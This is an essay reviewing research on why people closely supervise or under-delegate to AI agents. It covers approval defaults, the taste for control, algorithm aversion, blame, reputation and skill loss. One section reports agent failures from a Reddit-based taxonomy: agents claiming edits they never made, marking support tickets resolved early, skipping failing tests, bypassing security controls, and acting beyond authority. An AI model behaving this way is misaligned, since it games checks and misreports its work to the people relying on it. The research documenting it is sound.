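Detailed instructions can prevent good decisions as well as bad ones. Suppose the analyst names three datasets in the brief for the heat pump report and tells the agent to drop any country with a missing year. The agent will probably comply, even if a national statistics office published the missing figures last week. The analyst then gets a report with gaps, concludes the agent shows no initiative and writes a more detailed brief next time.

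The designer who wanted daily reports seems to have seen this risk, because he also told the AI to explore as widely as it liked between reports. Participants didn't write such permission into briefs for colleagues, whose freedom they took for granted. It is unclear how often tight briefs hold agents back, since nobody in the study compared the results of tight and loose briefs.

The effect should depend on what the brief restricts. A rule that the agent must not touch the payment code, or that three tests must pass, still lets it choose its method, but an instruction to use three particular datasets stops it from using a better fourth one. So a long brief can leave an agent plenty of freedom, and by preventing the worst outcomes it may make someone more willing to stop watching the agent.

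### Four causes that call for different remedies

Agents fail, sometimes badly, and that is reason enough to watch them on some tasks. But other causes could make people supervise more closely than the risk warrants, and reducing supervision would take a different change for each cause.

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce close supervision |
|---|---|
| The product asks for approval of each action | A different default setting |
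| People like being in control | A higher cost of keeping control, in time or money |
| People react more harshly to a machine's errors | Comparing the agent's error rate with a person's |
| Work seems better to people when they supervised it | Judging results without knowing who supervised them |

### Approval by default

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so new users start by supervising step by step without having decided to. Experienced users turn on full auto-approval more often, but it's unclear from Anthropic's records how much sooner they would have given the agent more freedom with a different default. The difference in delegation between Claude Code and Anthropic's other products also suggests that design matters, although people chose which product to use.

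Users may keep a default out of inertia, but they may also treat it as advice, reasonably assuming that the company that built the agent knows how far to trust it. That assumption could be wrong for a particular task, since the company has to choose one default for people editing a hobby website and people working on a bank's records.

Approval prompts can also make supervision look closer than it is. Someone who presses "approve" 40 times without reading has, in effect, given the agent full autonomy, but a log would show 40 human decisions. Default settings could therefore explain much of the recorded supervision even if users check little. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning new users different defaults, then comparing how closely they read the agent's actions as well as how many they approved.

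### What people pay to stay in control

People may also supervise an agent because they value control for its own sake. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) measured how much money people would give up to rely on themselves instead of a partner.

Participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, looked at logic questions for 15 seconds each. Some came from a quiz they would take later and some from their partner's quiz. They estimated their chance of answering each of their own questions correctly, and their partner's chance of answering each of his. They learned only afterward that they would choose between two bets. One paid $20 if they got a particular question right, and the other paid $20 if their partner got a different question right. Their estimates were on the screen as they chose.

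A participant who gave herself a 60% chance of success and her partner a 70% chance would expect to earn $12 by betting on herself and $14 by betting on him. If she bet on herself anyway, overconfidence couldn't be the reason, because her estimates already included any overconfidence.

Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions. If they had cared only about money, they would have done so in 56.4%, given their stated beliefs. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

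Participants varied widely around that average. In the working paper, the most common premium was zero, just over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to give up control. Telling participants more about their partner's ability made little difference, so the premium doesn't seem to come only from a dislike of the unknown.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a method for separating the value of making a decision from any practical advantage it brings. They found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide for its own sake. Both studies found a taste for control, but they differ on how common it is, possibly because having the right to decide is different from betting on one's own quiz answer.

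A premium of 8% to 15% is too small to explain large amounts of unnecessary supervision. The heat pump report takes 240 minutes by hand, so the premium would be worth 19 to 36 minutes. In the original example, step-by-step supervision took 101 minutes longer than a final check when an undetected error wasted 10 hours, but only 20 minutes longer when it wasted 100 hours. Liking control could therefore lead someone to supervise each step in the 100-hour case, but not in the 10-hour case.

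A $20 bet converts only loosely into minutes of office work. The participants also paid for control out of their own earnings, while a salaried analyst mostly uses the employer's time and might be happy to use more of it. In the quiz, keeping control meant doing the task oneself, whereas someone who approves an agent's actions keeps only a veto, which may be worth less to them.

### Harsher reactions to a machine's errors

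An analyst who sees an agent make a mistake may trust it less than she would trust a colleague who made the same mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this tendency in five studies of forecasting.

In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer. From application data, they predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates. Before the main task, one group saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the right answers. Another made 15 predictions and got feedback on them, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

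People would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. Yet those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, because they had seen its errors. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors had no clear effect on people's confidence in themselves.

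Even people who saw the model do better were among the least likely to choose it. They made up 83% of those who saw both sets of results across the five studies. In two of the studies, people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, although in the smaller of those two studies the effect among people who had seen the model do better could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

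The effect also appeared when people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. But they were more willing to bet on the model over someone else than over themselves, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whom an algorithm might replace. If so, professionals may be especially reluctant to trust an agent with their own work, though the evidence is weak because it comes from comparing separate studies.

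### When people prefer the algorithm

People don't necessarily distrust algorithms to begin with. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards it:

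weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward advice from an algorithm and 30% of the way toward the same advice from people. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds would move to about 156 with the algorithm's advice and about 154 with advice from people.

In another of their experiments, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some of what looks like dislike of machines is therefore attachment to one's own judgment.

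These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because the participants here had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the Dietvorst studies, people who hadn't seen the algorithm's results either preferred it or had no clear preference. So people may start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust too quickly once they see its errors.

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 people recruited online with 70 US national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts for their work. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the lay participants, who relied on it more. This looks more like experts' confidence in themselves than a bias against machines. If the same is true of agents, an expert who rewrites most of an agent's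 draft might also rewrite most of a junior colleague's.

### Does watching an agent make people trust it less?

People who approve each of an agent's actions see mistakes that they wouldn't see if they reviewed only the finished work. A coding agent, for example, may run a command, get an error message and correct itself within seconds. If people react to such errors as they did to the statistical model's, close supervision could make an agent seem less reliable than it is and so encourage more close supervision.

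Anthropic's records don't suggest that this usually happens, since experienced users approved actions one by one less often than newcomers did. But people put off by early mistakes may have stopped using the agent before becoming experienced, so the effect could still be common among those who left.

Errors could also matter less with an agent than with a forecasting model, because people can tell an agent what it got wrong. Participants had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, and people are often more willing to use even a simple algorithm if they can adjust it. On the other hand, Dietvorst and colleagues knew that their model was the better forecaster. An analyst who has seen an agent invent a sales figure has learned something about its reliability and has good reason to check the other figures.

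### Work seems better to the person who supervised it

Close supervision may also persist because it makes people think more highly of the result. In *Faith in Supervision and the Self-Enhancement Bias*, Pfeffer, Cialdini and colleagues (1998) studied this effect as a reason managers fail to delegate to employees.

Buell (1997) describes the experiment in an article for Stanford's business school. The researchers recruited 282 MBA students to help design a wristwatch advertisement, supposedly as managers or subordinates, but all of them played managers. The more involved and in control the students felt, the better they rated the advertisement, the subordinate and their own ability as managers. Pfeffer attributes this to a desire to think well of oneself.

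People who hadn't worked on the advertisement also rated it more highly when they believed a manager had supervised it more closely. The researchers call this a "faith in supervision" effect. It can't come from pride in one's own contribution, so it suggests a general belief that supervision improves work. That belief is often true, but in this experiment the extra supervision hadn't changed the product.

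If the same biases apply to agents, an analyst who approved 40 actions would rate the heat pump report more highly than an identical report she saw only when it was finished. She would overestimate how much her supervision had reduced the chance of an undetected error. Her manager might too, and feel safer with a report because someone had watched the agent produce it. The bias should be weaker for work with an objective test, such as code, which passes or fails regardless of who was watching.

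Both biases became weaker when the researchers spoke of team leaders and team members instead of supervisors and subordinates. It's hard to know whether calling an agent a teammate would have a similar effect, because the new wording also changed how people saw their own role. Pfeffer suggested a more forceful approach, giving managers so many direct reports that they have to delegate. Running several agents at once has a similar effect, since nobody can read every action of five agents working in parallel. But it would reduce necessary supervision as well as unnecessary supervision.

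### How far the experiments carry over to agents

None of these experiments on control, errors and supervision involved an AI agent. The studies of control and managerial bias paired participants with a person, or what appeared to be one, and the others used simple algorithms. Participants also made a few choices in a single session, whereas a professional may work with the same agent for months.

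More recent research supports the view that people have no fixed attitude to machines. MIT Sloan (2025) reports a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. MIT's *How we really judge AI* presents it as an attempt to reconcile algorithm aversion with algorithm appreciation. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a person and the task didn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise they tended to prefer a human.

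This pattern fits the developers who were happy to give agents a well-defined plan to carry out but kept work that required knowledge of the business. It explains less about step-by-step supervision, because the studies in the meta-analysis compared preferences for AI and for humans, and a developer who approves every command has already chosen the AI.

The older experiments may also be a poor guide to how people react now. In *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of consumer research, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) propose that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from the way researchers study it. People who use a chatbot every day have seen far more of its mistakes than anyone saw in 15 forecasts, and they still use it.

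*From Tools to Agents*, another meta-analysis, is more relevant here because it covers AI both as a tool and as an agent that can make some decisions itself. It combines 287 results from more than 119,000 people and includes capability among the characteristics relevant to acceptance. But people can accept an agent without leaving it to work alone, as many respondents to Stack Overflow's survey did.

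## How do employers and colleagues discourage delegation?

An analyst may believe that an agent would do the heat pump report well and still write it by hand, because she expects to be blamed if the agent gets it wrong. In the earlier example, when an undetected error loses the appliance maker 10 hours, the company does better if she delegates the report with a final check (117 minutes on average, against 240 by hand). But she would work 110 extra hours to avoid the blame, so she counts an error as a loss of 120 hours. That raises the average total for delegating to 249 minutes, and writing the report by hand looks better to her.

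Blame doesn't always have this effect. If she had a 1% chance of making an equally serious error by hand, and would get the same blame for it, working by hand would total 312 minutes and she should delegate after all. Blame discourages delegation most when the agent makes many more undetected errors than the person does, or when an employer forgives people's mistakes more readily than an agent's.

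### Responsibility without authority

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management) about the AI systems in their jobs. These were mostly diagnostic aids, loan-approval software and scheduling tools rather than agents built on language models. The interviews are still relevant because some of these workplaces had separated the authority to make a decision from the responsibility for it.

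The doctors could overrule the software and answered for the result. At the banks, software approved or refused loans and staff had to explain the outcome. One banker said that when rejected customers want reasons, "they're asking me", not the system. A loan officer recalled being unable to tell two friends in very similar circumstances why only one of them got a loan. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the software had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it.

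Lee and colleagues describe an "accountability-authority asymmetry" in which workers still answer for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide has moved to an AI system.

The bankers' interviews suggest why someone might decline to delegate, but they don't show anyone doing so, because the bankers hadn't chosen this arrangement. An analyst who delegates a report is better off than the bankers because she can rewrite it. But if the board asks why the report leaves out Portugal, she may have to defend a decision the agent made without her noticing. Watching every step would prepare her for that question, but asking the agent to list its main choices and explain them would take less time.

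Accountability can also make people rely on AI too much. In the management interviews, workers could follow the system without explaining themselves but had to justify not following it. A recruiting director said that once a recommendation had appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The effect of accountability therefore depends on which choice an employer expects people to justify, and in an office where everyone writes reports by hand, people have to justify delegating.

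### Rules that name a responsible person

Some professions have formal rules about who answers for the work. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates the auditors who check companies' accounts in the United Kingdom, published guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. It describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). Under the guidance, the firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, remain fully responsible for the audit's quality. If an agent compares 400 invoices with delivery records and misses a fictitious sale, the FRC will still hold the firm and the partner responsible.

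A partner can answer for an agent's work without watching it compare each invoice, as partners have long done with junior staff, and the FRC wants its guidance to support firms that adopt AI. But partners know roughly what a trainee can do and which mistakes trainees tend to make, and they have much less experience with a new agent. They therefore have good reason to ask for evidence about the agent before delegating, and to check its work closely until they have it.

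Legal regulators tie supervision more directly to an agent's autonomy. The Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-208* (2026) advises lawyers that they must supervise agents more carefully because agents act without immediate human intervention. The State Bar of California, in its *Generative AI Practical Guidance*, expects lawyers to understand how autonomous an agentic system is, when it may act without prompting and which data it can reach. Lawyers who give an agent more freedom therefore take on more work themselves, which uses up part of the time saved.

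### What the company allows

Employers also limit delegation. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, studied ten junior software engineers, with at most a year of full-time experience, and ten senior engineers, with at least five years. Five of the seniors described the unwritten knowledge behind their work and helped choose a realistic debugging task. The ten juniors then worked on it for 30 minutes with Cursor. The other five seniors reviewed the juniors' code and prompts without knowing who had written them. The researchers also interviewed the engineers about their everyday use of AI.

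Researchers concluded that company policy limits how much engineers leave to AI more than the engineers' own preferences do. Policies, default tool settings and automated checks on shared code determine much of what engineers delegate before they make any personal choice. One lead engineer at a financial technology company used two coding agents, but not at work. Within these limits, senior engineers kept control by giving agents detailed instructions, while juniors struggled to find a balance between relying on agents too much and avoiding them.

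The researchers ranked policy above preference based on their interpretation of interviews with 20 people, whom they found through LinkedIn and referrals. They didn't measure how much either mattered. But the ranking agrees with what Alami and colleagues found at the Danish software company, where compliance rules were among the main limits on AI use.

When an engineer obeys an employer's ban on agents, any mistake is the employer's. A bank that keeps agents away from customer records may have correctly judged that a single leak would cost more than the agents could save. Another bank may have the same ban because nobody has reviewed it for two years, and that ban probably makes its entire staff under-delegate.

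Policy can also push people to use AI more than they think wise. In a Howdy.com survey of more than 1,000 full-time US professionals, reported by the news site HR Dive, about one in five felt pressure to use AI in situations where they were unsure about it.

### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Someone whose employer permits delegation may still worry about how it looks. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with more than 4,400 participants, that tested whether people have this worry and whether it is justified. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes how each experiment worked.

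In one study, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone about the tool. In another study, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others, regardless of the employee's age, gender or occupation.

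In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. They knew that their own pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI themselves tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users. In the fourth, 1,006 people assessed candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. For the digital tasks, the penalty for using AI disappeared, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to the job.

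A professional whose colleagues use AI heavily may have little to fear from delegating to it, at least when the task obviously suits AI. Research described in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* found that using AI for code or schedules attracts far less criticism than using it for social tasks. The penalty may also shrink with time. *Inspired or entitled?*, an October 2026 paper, argues that AI use reveals less about a colleague once it becomes standard practice. The participants in the Reif experiments were judging strangers from brief descriptions, and Reif thinks the effect could be weaker among people who already know each other's work.

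Engineers judge each other for using AI. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,026 engineers in which reviewers saw identical code. They rated the author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Some reduction may be reasonable, because code written with AI is weaker evidence of what its author can do alone, but that doesn't explain the larger penalty for women. An engineer who wants a promotion has a reason to avoid the penalty whether or not it is fair.

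Workers can protect their reputations by not telling colleagues that they use AI. In the interviews for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), one worker thought it best not to "agitate" older colleagues by mentioning generative AI. A data analyst was surprised to discover that his boss used it too. People who hide their use may still delegate a lot, but a chatbot in a private window is easier to hide than an agent that edits shared files or emails clients. Concern about reputation might therefore steer people towards assistant-style use rather than away from AI altogether, though none of these studies tested that.

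### What people do when an evaluator can see

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured whether concern about appearances changes behaviour. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images into categories. For each image, workers chose an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then revise their choice. The job took 30 minutes and paid $10. Workers knew that 30% of them would be offered the same job again at double the rate, and that a human resources specialist's assessments would guide the selection.

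Some workers learned that the specialist would see only the accuracy of their final answers. Others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. Almog told everyone that the specialist had been told to pick the people likely to be most accurate at the same task, with the same AI help.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their choice was private and in 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their final accuracy on the images fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when they were observed. Observed workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers became no better at judging when to follow the AI.

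This is unusually direct evidence that people use AI too little for reasons unrelated to its quality, because each image had a known answer and everyone had the same AI. The workers also seem to have been partly right about evaluators. Almog later rehired some of them to assess one another and paid them according to the accuracy of the person they were paired with. These evaluators penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer.

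Even so, the workers under observation would probably have made a better impression on these evaluators by using the AI as freely as the workers whose switching was private. Per 100 images, they made 4.3 fewer switches, which at that rate would spare them a penalty worth about one and a half wrong answers, but they gave 2.7 more wrong answers.

To find out what the workers feared, Almog also had them choose, after the task, whether their public feedback on Upwork should highlight their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also disclose whether they had used AI more than average. They seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves to future employers, which is different from a threat to their own sense of identity. Reassurance didn't help, since a third group knew that the specialist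 had heard about their good track records and still relied on the AI less than workers whose switching was private.

Accepting advice about an image is a much smaller step than handing over a project, and a drop of 4.3 percentage points is modest. Almog expects larger effects in ordinary workplaces, where people are less sure how others will assess them. The effects could also be smaller, because a manager knows far more than two percentages about a long-time employee.

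### Teaching an agent to do one's job

An agent often needs information that only an experienced colleague could provide, such as which customers will accept a late delivery. Companies can now store this knowledge as a "skill", a reusable package of instructions and examples that an agent reads before starting a task. The person who writes the skill may wonder whether the company will still need them.

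*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether people are less willing to share their expertise with AI than with other people. The 61 participants worked full-time in management, sales, human resources or marketing, and each completed a simulated task from their own field. Salespeople, for example, handled a customer who wanted a bigger discount than they were authorized to approve. Participants explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model then turned all this into a draft skill for an AI agent, which participants could correct.

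The researchers then asked whether an organisation could store the material for reuse. A randomly chosen half of the participants read that human professionals would use it, and the other half read that AI systems would. In the first group, 30 of 31 agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of 30 in the second (76.7%). The difference is statistically significant, but the sample is so small that the size of the difference is very uncertain.

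People who considered sharing with AI expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them than the other group did (4.07 against 3.10 on a seven-point scale). Five of them brought up replacement unprompted, compared with one person in the other group. Fear of replacement can't be the whole explanation, since some participants doubted that AI could handle nuance or emotion. Participants in the AI group also expected to be much more willing to share if they were given credit and could correct or withdraw their material.

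It can be rational for workers to withhold knowledge that their employer might use to train AI. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models this choice over two periods. In the first, workers decide how much of their knowledge to reveal, and the firm trains an AI system on the records. In the second, they renegotiate pay. The firm can now get some of the work done without them, so they have less bargaining power and their wages fall. Workers who foresee this reveal less in the first period, which reduces the firm's immediate output and leaves it with a worse AI system later. In some cases, everyone would gain if the firm promised never to train AI on its workers' data.

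The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes one version of an experiment that fits the model, with 971 participants from the survey site Prolific. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's work, including these participants' own survey answers. The others watched a similar video without that information. When offered $10 for permission to share their past answers, 41% of the first group refused, compared with 25% of the second. These participants are paid to answer surveys, so an AI trained on their answers could compete with them directly. A market analyst may see the threat as more remote.

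When people withhold expertise from an agent, delegation becomes a worse choice for their colleagues too. If the agent's instructions don't cover how the team treats incomplete data, each analyst has to explain it in every brief or repair the result. Briefing and repair take longer, and undetected errors become more likely. Colleagues may then correctly conclude that the agent lacks the context their work requires.

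A larger trial, registered by Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) in *Creating AI Coworkers*, is under way at a consulting firm and due to end in July 2027. It invited about 5,000 employees to create agents based on their own knowledge. Half of them, chosen by team, can earn recognition, better promotion prospects and rights they keep if they leave. If these rewards greatly increase sign-ups, career worries were probably part of what held people back.

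### Do leaders see resistance from their staff?

Business leaders don't seem to see their employees' reluctance as a major problem. When the technology news outlet The Information surveyed 281 readers in August 2025, only 14% named workforce resistance as a primary barrier to adopting agents, the lowest share for any barrier. The most common barriers were data privacy and security, a lack of proven products, and difficulty finding uses that would pay for themselves. The Information published the results as partner content, with comments from an executive at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells AI services.

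This is evidence against the idea that many employees openly refuse to use agents, but it is less informative about quieter pressures. Chief executives and owners made up 30% of the respondents, and they may not know that an analyst writes a report herself for fear of blame, since she has little reason to tell them. A company that restricts agents to protect its data also limits delegation without resistance from its staff.

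Employees were more sceptical of the agents themselves. Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and United Kingdom in the same month. According to HR Dive, 62% considered agents unreliable and 54% expected them to create extra work. Respondents said they would delegate 27% of their work to agents at that point and more than 40% within three years.

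Doubts about quality are therefore a strong alternative explanation for low use, alongside blame and reputation, and many of those doubts were probably justified in August 2025. Employers may have contributed to them. Almost half of the respondents thought agents might not understand their team's work, and only 38% of organisations had provided training, though 82% of workers considered it essential. Asana has a commercial interest in persuading companies to redesign work around AI, but most of The Information's readers also named reliability as a top concern.

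More reliable agents would weaken some of these pressures even if employers changed nothing. If the chance of an undetected error in the heat pump report fell from 2% to 1%, the average total for delegating it would be 177 minutes for the analyst who dreads the blame, compared with 240 minutes for writing it herself. But a more reliable agent would not reassure an analyst who fears she is training her replacement.

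## When is close supervision the right choice?

Even people with nothing to fear from colleagues or an employer may be right to supervise an agent closely. Agents can make serious mistakes that are hard to spot, and checking their work can take longer than doing it by hand. People who stop doing the work may also lose the ability to check it. Delegating less is good judgment where these problems apply, even if it looks like under-delegation.

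### What goes wrong when people delegate

For an October 2026 study, Mittal and colleagues at Microsoft Research collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums where people discuss AI agents. They looked for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't wanted, and left out cases where it couldn't solve the problem. They first listed failure types by reading posts, then had a language model search thousands more posts for types they had missed. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 types in seven groups.

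| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | It makes a consequential change without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It sounds surer than the evidence allows |
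| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names to a stranger |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | It "fixes" a failing test by skipping it |

Some of these failures make the work look better than it is. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. Another measured a customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved requests, and the agent began marking requests as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. A user who relied on the agents' summaries would have missed both failures.

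About 2.7% of the posts described a failure, but we can't calculate how often agents fail from this, since few people post each time a task goes well and the posts therefore don't show how many tasks were delegated. Users are also more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones, and they can't post about failures they never noticed. The software that sorted the posts missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

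The Reddit posts don't show which failures are most common. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, asking each about five types of failure. How often a type appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many of these users had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03). Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, yet 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. The survey doesn't provide a failure rate either, because users reported only whether they had ever experienced a failure, not how often.

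The survey's participants considered the more severe failures harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). Bypassing a security control, for example, was among the failures they rated most severe and hard to spot. If they are right, a quick check may miss an agent's serious mistakes even when it catches the harmless ones.

However, participants rated short written scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type. Those who had experienced a failure thought it less severe and easier to notice than those who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to delegate again. Some of the correlation may come from people imagining the worst about unfamiliar failures. But experience can also reassure people too much, because they remember only the failures they noticed.

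### A convincing model with a hidden flaw

Ma and colleagues directly observed a hidden flaw of this kind. For the data-science task, their 20 professionals had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a real hiring test, but participants had 30 minutes, while job applicants had several days. The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had actually left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information.

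Left to itself, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same data it then used to make predictions. Suppose it assumes that anyone whose meetings have fallen by half has left, then uses the number of meetings to predict who will leave. The model may appear to be more than 90% accurate, but it has only reproduced the agent's own rule. Data scientists call this label leakage. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had one with this flaw, and none of the 11, including four experts, noticed it.

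People who delegated more completed more of the task. Six of the 12 novices produced a full working program with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. Four experts spent their time breaking the problem down, steering the agent and criticising its work, and completed an average of 16% of what the task required, compared with 79% for people who reviewed the agent's work superficially. Experts understood their own models better, though, scoring an average of 51% on questions about them, compared with 22% for novices.

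The study is better evidence that delegation reduces understanding than that it reduces quality. According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Average validity was 52% among people who let the agent build the model and 62% among those who steered the work themselves, but with only 17 solutions to grade, the difference was not statistically significant.

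The experts' choice still looks reasonable for many real decisions. The company in the exercise wanted to know whether to invest in the feature, and it could have spent a lot of money because of a meaningless 90% accuracy figure. With an unfinished analysis, it would at least have known that the question was still open. If the task had been a rough demonstration that nobody would build on, the experts would have given up too much.

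### When checking takes longer than doing

In the best-known experiment on experienced developers, METR randomly assigned 246 tasks from 16 open-source developers to be done with or without AI between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. People can therefore be badly wrong about whether AI saves them time, even on work they know well. The trial measured total time, including writing prompts and waiting, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from checking.

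That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). A negative number in the table means developers finished sooner with AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
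| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. METR also considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers had trouble reporting how long a task took because they did other work while the agent was running. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but its data are only weak evidence of how much more.

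Developers may have had some idea of where AI would help. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI made developers 6% faster across the whole sample, but 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. So a developer who keeps an agent away from certain tasks may be right that it would help less with them.

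People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code in January 2026 suggested time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they used it for, which METR (2026) treats as a loose upper limit on their overall gain.

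More recently, METR has avoided the problem of people refusing to work without AI by comparing two models. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a program run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. Everyone used AI, so the pilot can't show whether using AI is better than working by hand. But someone who found that an older model wasted their time has good reason to try a newer one.

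None of these studies separates checking from the rest of the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) comes closer, using records from 718 companies up to March 2026. It compares companies that adopted coding agents at different times with one another and with companies that hadn't. Adoption increased the amount of code written by 30% but had no clear effect on the number of software tasks completed. The estimates rule out an increase in completed tasks of more than 12%.

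After companies adopted agents, review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. A developer who delegates a feature may therefore save an hour but add an hour to a colleague's reviewing. By supervising the agent more closely, the developer might catch some problems in the code before the colleague sees them, though Chen and Stratton didn't test this. Their figures also describe whole companies, where some engineers may hardly have used the agents.

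### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

Checking an AI's work takes skill, and people may need to keep doing a task themselves to stay good at judging it. Some of the cancer specialists who used an AI planning tool, and several of the software engineers, worried about losing that skill. The clearest measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen.

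*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) that tracked 19 experienced doctors at four centres. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study wasn't randomised. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics objected that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the researchers hadn't reported how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination also didn't fall significantly.

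A Norwegian trial better designed to detect skill loss found none. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the less experienced doctors, the share was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear gain or loss of skill in either group.

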